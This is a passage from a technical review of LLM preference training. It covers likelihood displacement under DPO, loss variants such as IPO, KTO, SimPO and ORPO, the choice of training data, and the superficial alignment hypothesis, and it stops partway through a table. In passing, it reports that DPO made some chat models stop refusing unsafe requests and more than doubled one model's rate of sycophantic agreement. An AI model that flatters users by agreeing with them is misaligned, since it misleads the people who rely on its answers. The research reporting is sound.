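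Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected responses in a test set became much less likely after DPO. But a response's likelihood can fall during part of training and still end higher than it began. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the chosen responses' implicit reward rose under DPO and then fell to about +2, which means they were still more likely than under the reference model. The rejected responses' reward fell to −25. Two modified losses reached almost the same gap of 27 with higher chosen rewards, so, as in the worked example, the gap alone doesn't show how likely the chosen responses became.

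Displacement does not always make a model worse. In *AIPO* (2024), a DPO-like loss improved performance even though the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable. It is riskier in maths, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to harm performance in maths and reasoning.

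### Why chosen responses lose probability

The loss alone cannot explain the one-token results. DPO pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down by equal amounts, and leaves all other logits unchanged, because the remaining terms of the two gradients cancel. If the logits could move independently, the chosen token's probability would always rise, so the fall must come from the weights that produce the logits.

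To get a token's logit, the model multiplies a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector that belongs to the token. Razin and colleagues show that DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Every token whose own vector points that way gains. Suppose, as a simplification, that the tokens' vectors differ in a single entry, which is higher for more positive words. Subtracting the entry for "Never" from the entry for "No" gives −1 − (−2) = +1, so a step of size 1 has this effect:

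| Token | Entry | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| "Never" (rejected) | −2 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | +2 | +2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has increased far more. "No" differs from "Never" in being less negative, and training moved the model in that direction.

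In longer responses, the words that the two have in common also matter. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log probabilities and find that one small DPO step changes them by approximately

chosen: C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: C(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is positive and g⁺·g⁻ measures how far the gradients point the same way. If ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 16 and g⁺·g⁻ is 6, the chosen response changes by −2C and the rejected one by −10C. The gap grows, but both fall. If the chosen response has the larger gradient instead, both can rise, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress an unsafe answer.

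One experiment used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one gained probability. When both labels were followed by "sentiment", the chosen response lost probability, and it lost more when they were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". After the first word, DPO pushes the same words up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, in nearly the same context. If a word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, the pushes on its logit are +0.1 and −0.2, so the net push is downward.

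Word overlap predicts displacement poorly on real data, however. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by a score with the same form as the condition in *A Common Pitfall*:

H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over each response. DPO was run on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of word changes needed to turn one response into the other showed no such pattern. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, so length explains part of the result.

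Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the lost probability tends to go. Once two responses have diverged, the rejected one's tokens have contexts of their own, where the only direct push is downwards. Pushing a token down raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the likeliest token gains most. Here is one step of size 1 against a token that was already unlikely:

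| | Likeliest token | Second | Third | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The rejected token could lose at most 0.01 of probability, so most of the 0.10 gained by the most likely token came from the other two. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When they trained small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO, all of the many kinds of response they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen answers. Meanwhile, the log probability of the most likely token, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63. This could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

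Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely under the model, as it often is when people or other models wrote the data. This is a reason to prefer on-policy pairs, but they don't guarantee safety, since the chat models that stopped refusing were trained only on pairs they had generated themselves.

SFT before DPO also contributes to displacement. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that chosen responses' implicit rewards fell on a summarisation task when SFT came first, but stayed above zero without it. SFT on the chosen responses makes them typical of the reference model, and the average log ratio over the reference model's own samples is −KL(π₀‖π), which is never positive. This argument applies only to the average over all responses, so the chosen responses' log ratios can still rise if others fall further. Displacement doesn't require SFT, because Razin and colleagues also saw it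 in base models.

### Remedies

The most common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, which directly penalises lowering its probability. Pang and colleagues did this with their maths pairs, dividing the added term by the response's length. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
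| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 |

Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, while adding the SFT term made them more likely. The combination scored much higher than either SFT or DPO alone, so the wrong solutions provided useful information, but only when something kept the correct ones from becoming less likely. Doing SFT before DPO did not work as well as including the SFT term in the loss. Repeating the procedure with fresh solutions raised the score to 81.6 after four rounds.

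It is less clear what the downward push contributes elsewhere. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured DPO's two pushes separately. The upward push accounted for most of the effect on data similar to the training data, while the downward push had a visible effect only on unfamiliar data, late in training. The downward push had an ambiguous effect on how often judges preferred the model's answers.

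Choosing better pairs was the most effective fix for the refusal problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in SFT before running DPO. This makes those responses more likely at first, so pushing them down should squeeze the rest of the distribution less. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, these figures were 67% and 54%.

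Other remedies change the optimiser or the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss and proposes an optimiser that avoids them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective. The new loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard tests.

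### Are SFT and DPO both reward learning?

The SFT and DPO losses can both be written in terms of the log ratio in DPO's implicit reward, log(π(y)/π₀(y)). For any fixed reference model π₀, lowering the SFT loss, −log π(y), is the same as raising this log ratio. SFT raises it for each demonstrated response, while DPO raises the difference between its values for the preferred and rejected responses.

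In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that SFT amounts to inferring a reward from demonstrations. They start from an imitation objective in which the policy must match an expert's behaviour while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. They rewrite this as a search over reward functions. For each candidate reward, an inner step finds the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence, and an outer step adjusts the reward in favour of the expert's responses. The inner step is the RLHF problem again, so its solution has the same log-ratio form. If total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) measures the mismatch with the expert, the objective reduces to the SFT objective, the average of log π(y) over the demonstrations, plus terms they treat as constant.

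The result assumes that the starting model is the best policy for some initial reward and that the expected reward after the end of a response is constant. It also depends on using total variation, since other measures give different losses. The formula that Wang and colleagues use for total variation is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½. A log ratio can fall outside that range, so the derivation does not cover SFT that moves a model far from its base.

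From this account, they infer that SFT should use a smaller learning rate when DPO will follow. The reference model appears in the final objective only as a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and nothing holds the policy near the base model. The mathematics does not imply that the rate should be smaller, since a small rate shortens each step without pulling the model back. The mathematics also does not give a value for the best rate.

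They tested the idea by cutting the SFT learning rate from the usual 0.00002 to 0.000005 for Llama-3-8B and 0.000001 for Mistral-7B, then running the same DPO training. The scores are win rates, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for answer length.

| Model after DPO | Test | Usual SFT rate | Lower SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 19.7 | 21.1 |
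| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 11.7 | 21.6 |

(The paper gives the largest relative gain as 25%, but a rise from 15.6 to 21.5 is 38%.) The lower rate did not always help. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, Mistral scored 14.9 on Arena-Hard at the lower rate and 22.6 at the usual one. The models with the usual rate were public ones trained by another team, so more than the learning rate may have differed. A lower rate could also help by reducing overfitting or forgetting, in which case the theory would not be needed to explain the gains.

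Two other measures of mismatch give SFT losses in which the reference model does affect the gradient. Most scores were slightly lower after SFT with these losses, but DPO then raised Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score to 23.1 and 23.6, compared with 21.5 after ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate. Llama gained less than a point. These results fit the theory better than the learning-rate result does, and they agree with the earlier finding that the best SFT checkpoint can be a poor starting point for further training.

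SFT and DPO can change a model's behaviour in different ways, even if both learn an implicit reward. Wang and colleagues split their data into four parts and alternated between the two methods. The length-adjusted win rate rose to 8.1, 11.9 and 13.3 after the first three rounds of DPO, but each following round of SFT brought it back down to about 5. Training on both losses at once also gave poor results, although on maths it had worked better than either loss alone. They suggest that combining the methods may work better when the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour, which is more likely for verified maths solutions than for typical chat responses.

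## Which changes to preference optimisation matter?

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, each usually meant to fix a specific fault in it. Comparisons often include IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. Much of the difference in performance between them disappears when researchers use the same model and data and tune every method.

### IPO: a target for the gap

DPO widens the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. If people prefer the chosen response with probability P, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(P/(1 − P))/β, which grows without limit as P approaches 1. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every preference looks certain and no value of β limits the gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic.

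Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared error instead:

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the gap. If training pushes the gap past 1/(2β), the loss pulls it back. With β = 0.1, the two losses aim for these gaps:

| Share of people who prefer the chosen response | Best gap for DPO | Best gap for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

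IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap.

### KTO: labels without pairs

An app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects verdicts on single responses, which DPO cannot use directly. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response. Its loss is

good response: λ⁺(1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad response: λ⁻(1 − σ(β(z − r)))

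where r is the response's log ratio and z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss on a good response falls as its log ratio rises above z, and the loss on a bad response falls as its log ratio drops below z. The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind. As *SimPER* (2025) points out, this gives KTO three settings to tune, compared with one for DPO.

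The loss is nearly flat at both extremes, so a response the model gets badly wrong has little effect on the update. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but the model also learns little from a very hard example.

### SimPO: no reference model

DPO needs the reference model's probability for every response, which takes extra memory or computation. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) does without it and compares the average log probability per token:

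L = −log σ((β/n⁺) log π(y⁺) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻) − γ)

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the token lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is a target margin. This loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so staying close depends on a low learning rate and short training.

Per-token averages are much smaller than sums over whole responses, so SimPO needs a larger β than DPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO and from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response reaches the margin when its average log probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, which means its tokens are about 1.6 times as likely by geometric mean. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, they would have to be about 150 times as likely.

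### ORPO, and DPO with an SFT term

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) was designed to replace both SFT and DPO with a single stage. Let p(y) be the geometric average of a response's token probabilities, and o(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)) its odds. The loss is

L = −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log o(y⁺) − log o(y⁻))

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss averaged over tokens, and the second favours the chosen response over the rejected one. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second term is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 when λ = 1. ORPO also needs no reference model.

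Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether combining supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation into one stage works. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, tuned each method, and measured win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
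|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's second term alone | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Running SFT as a separate stage before preference optimisation raised ORPO's scores by more than half and brought it close to DPO. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage removed the benefit. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that ORPO's second term already contains −log p(y⁺), so the SFT term may be redundant.

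An added SFT term can help DPO, however. The combined loss is

L = L_DPO − (λ/n⁺) log π(y⁺)

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) calls this kind of loss regularised preference optimisation and uses the extra term to anchor the likelihood of the chosen response. The same combination worked well for Pang and colleagues on verified maths solutions, which are safer to imitate than typical chat answers.

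### Why answers get longer

Human and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen responses in a preference dataset are often longer than the rejected ones, and a model trained on them learns to write more. DPO can add to this because it sums log ratios over tokens, so a long chosen response can reduce the loss with a much smaller change to each token than a short one. For example, raising the total log ratio by 5 takes an average increase of 0.01 per token in a 500-token response and 0.1 in a 50-token response.

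DPO can make a model's answers much longer, even when the loss includes a correction for length. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Swiss family of fully open models, reports that DPO with such a loss on a fixed dataset lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's answers from 253 to 495 tokens on average.

That correction, length-normalised DPO, divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens before comparing the two responses. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it with β = 5 for an OLMo 2 model, and Xu and colleagues used β = 25. For a 250-token response, these values are equivalent to 0.02 and 0.1 in standard DPO, where 0.1 is the usual choice. For a 1,000-token response, they are equivalent to 0.005 and 0.025.

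Adding normalisation without raising β also effectively reduces β. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) noted this effect and found that normalisation significantly hurt its method on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The test does not show whether the normalisation itself or the lower effective β did the harm.

Normalising the loss also leaves the length bias in the data, so another approach is to control the lengths of the training responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model family, reports that length control during DPO lowered scores at that stage but gave better results after reinforcement learning.

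The scoring can also allow for length, though this doesn't make the model's answers shorter. AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model of how answer length affects the judge's choices, then estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This can change the ranking. In the ORPO table, the two-stage version is ahead of DPO on the adjusted score and behind on the unadjusted one, although both differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

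### Comparisons with the model and data fixed

In their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same SFT model on the same preference pairs with eight different losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. In summarising forum posts, the models trained with seven of the losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the model trained with the eighth won 87%. The SFT model alone won 36%.

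On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were larger:

| Loss | What it compares | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | The two responses in a pair | 21.5 |
| ORPO (second term) | The two responses in a pair | 20.9 |
| IPO | The two responses in a pair | 19.1 |
| DPO | The two responses in a pair | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Each response separately | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Each response separately | 15.2 |
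| NCA | Each response separately | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Each response separately | 13.5 |

The margin of error is about two points, so the ranking within the top four means little. But all four losses that compare a pair of responses beat all four that score each response separately, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. If the type of loss made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 70 times. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no clear separation. The study did not test KTO, which is convenient but also scores responses separately, so it may perform worse too.

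Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses of the second kind use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which does not help to rank them. They expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and does poorly on a very hard one with either kind of loss.

Tuning could matter far more than the choice of loss. The original ORPO and ASFT have no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate on the summarising task by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4 points.

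Other comparisons with tuned hyperparameters also find little difference between the leading losses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that SimPO, with a search over β and γ, improved an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by 5.2 points on average, about one point less than DPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google ran more than 3,500 experiments on 17 methods with a 2-billion-parameter model. IPO and DPO were both in the top group, but the judge was right only about 70% of the time and compared answers to just 200 prompts, so the study could not detect small differences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared the main variants on four starting models and found no consistent winner.

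In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths with DPO and 19 other losses, running each five times but not tuning the methods individually. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO was highest at 53.9% and SimPO lowest at 38.2%. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so five runs per method could easily miss a real gain of four points.

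SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO, and its settings may explain why. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected response's. The gradient from every pair therefore stays close to full strength during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO, but a software bug had made the repeated runs identical, so each score is effectively from a single run. The scores also depend heavily on answer format, as the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking. On a harder set of maths problems, the five methods Li tested with the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored within 0.54 points of each other.

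### Better chosen responses, or better contrasts?

Changing the training pairs can have a larger effect than switching between well-tuned losses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts as best, high, medium, low or worst. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on different combinations of these responses.

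| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by at most 2.9. Pairs with better chosen responses usually also have a wider quality gap, so Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. *AIR* (2025) reported a similar result, with high-scoring pairs outperforming low-scoring pairs of the same margin by 9.35 overall.

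Pan and colleagues compared training with and without rejected responses. Continuing SFT on the best responses alone scored 35.8. DPO with the same chosen responses, and the current model's own answers as the rejected ones, scored 37.6.

But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that weak chosen responses can also work. In its experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote the chosen and rejected responses, and the 8-billion-parameter model still improved. A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows how this is possible. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions π⁺ and π⁻, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

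π₀(y) × (π⁺(y)/π⁻(y))^(1/β)

Suppose the model in training answers a question correctly 60% of the time, while the chosen responses are correct 50% of the time and the rejected ones 30%. With β = 1, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1 and the wrong one 0.4 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.29. Normalising these weights gives an ideal policy that is right 78% of the time, whereas SFT that perfectly imitated the chosen responses would lower accuracy to 50%. Unlike SFT, DPO can learn from the difference between two weak sources.

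This does not always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested it on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The recommended kind of pair underperformed, and average gains across the different pairs of response-writing models were under one percentage point.

The choice of pairs also affects behaviour that ordinary benchmarks may miss. Some pairs in Olmo 3's preference data combine a response from Qwen3-32B with a worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. Others were chosen with a GPT model as judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the Qwen pairs alone.

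### Responses from the model in training

Adding on-policy responses helped more when the rest of the data were good. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs that used the model's own responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With the better data, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

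Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, the model being trained wrote 12 responses to each prompt, another model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. The same procedure made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues trained that model first on fixed pairs written by 24 other models, then with online DPO.

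These results suggest that the source and quality of the responses matter more than the choice among the leading pairwise losses. The four tuned pairwise losses scored within 2.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard, while improving the chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 11 points and using some on-policy data raised them by about 5. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, and none of these studies varied both the loss and the data while tuning each combination.

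### What each stage adds in Olmo 3

The *Olmo 3* report gives scores after every stage for models that reason before answering. DPO used about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The table covers the 32-billion-parameter model and includes an average over all 17 scores in the report. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which continued the same reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 updates.

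| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
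| PopQA (obscure facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO raised the average by 2.0 points and the first run of reinforcement learning by 1.7, but they improved different skills. DPO contributed most of the gain in coding and all of the gain in chat, but made the model worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss but lost some of the chat improvement. With longer training, the chat score fell back to its level after SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern, averaging 62.2 after SFT, 64.3 after DPO and 67.1 after reinforcement learning, although its chat score kept rising.

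These figures understate DPO's contribution if it also prepares the model for the next stage. The Olmo developers found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

Apertus 1.5 uses the opposite order, with reinforcement learning before DPO. Preference training then raised the average on its own set of tests from 49.3 to 54.8 for the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the larger one. The larger model gained 25.9 points on chat, though its answers had become much longer during the first round of DPO.

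## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Olmo 3's average score rose at every stage of training, but this does not show whether tuning added an ability or made better use of one the base model already had. Arguments about this often conflate three claims. Tuning might teach new facts, such as the result of an election held after the pretraining text ended. It might teach new skills, such as solving a kind of problem that the base model cannot solve with any prompt. Or it might teach only new response habits, such as answering a question and then stopping, instead of adding more questions. The evidence that tuning teaches habits is stronger than the evidence that it teaches facts or skills.

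### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means any tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. If they were right, a small set of examples should be enough for this tuning.

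They therefore fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts cover many subjects, but the responses share the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA 65B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

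A few dialogues also made LIMA better at conversation. Its original 1,000 training examples contained none, and it failed to follow the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argue that the model must have learned to converse in pretraining, because 30 examples could hardly have taught it.

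The test had weaknesses. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and the group that wrote them had been in contact with the group that wrote training prompts. More importantly, every score was a subjective judgement, and none of the tests checked answers against an answer key.

### Which tokens does tuning change?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. A tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model received the request and the tuned model's answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. It ranked the tuned model's choice first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

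The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "sorry" and "Here", which often begin a caveat, a refusal or a list. Words that carried the facts of an answer usually ranked first in the base model too. The two models differed most in the first few tokens.

This is good evidence that the base model already had the facts, but the method makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was always given the tuned model's preceding words, and after "Thank you for asking! The" an answer is the natural continuation. The models also differ at 22.3% of positions, which is about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer. In a maths solution, one different token could decide whether the result is right.

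Lin and colleagues then tried to imitate tuning without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, starts every prompt with general instructions for an assistant and three example answers in a polished style, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Simple prompt, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
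|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, the test of two-turn conversations. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that base models using URIAL scored below their official tuned versions in most cases. Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 out of 10 with URIAL, and its tuned version scored 7.86. The gap was widest on the second turn, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 with URIAL and the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03.

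Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which make the model always choose the most likely token, after a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. When they used the same high-quality examples either in the prompt or for SFT, first-turn scores were almost identical, but SFT did clearly better on second turns. So part of the official models' lead probably comes from their much larger training sets.

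### Following instructions without instruction data

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses alone, each after an empty prompt, and compared it with the same model tuned on the full instruction-response pairs. With a language model as judge, the response-only version won 43.3% of comparisons against the fully tuned one, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%.

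The response-only model was tuned without any examples of which answer belongs to which request, so it must have learned the connection in pretraining. In a further test, the base model assigned a request's real response a higher probability than the response to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%). So the base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave even higher probability to text that was not an answer.

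Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with prompts. Deleting the questions from URIAL's three examples and keeping the answers lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each question with the wrong answer cut the score to 5.04.

Hewitt and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time. The model won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on maths word problems, 22.9% after poems, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes. These models gave more or less normal answers to unrelated requests, instead of replying with poems or code. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game and won 2.1%.

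Finally, they replaced training with three handwritten rules. The rules give each possible next token w a score r(w), and the combined model's probabilities are proportional to

p(w) × exp(r(w))

where p is the base model's probability. One rule gradually favours ending the answer, another penalises tokens that the answer has already used, and the third raises or lowers 15 fixed tokens by the same amount at every position. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping any one of them cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

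Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instruction examples, which could explain its results. But OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any, still won 43.7% of its comparisons after training on responses alone. Instruction following therefore seems easy to bring out. These win rates do not measure absolute answer quality, because every comparison was against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples.

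### Style scores and accuracy can disagree

When a test has right answers, a thousand examples no longer look sufficient. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, multi-step questions and precise instructions. Scores roughly followed the curve

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. On such a curve, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, each doubling would raise the score by about 15%. The pattern has to break down eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

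They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 examples of the test task. GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task examples | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
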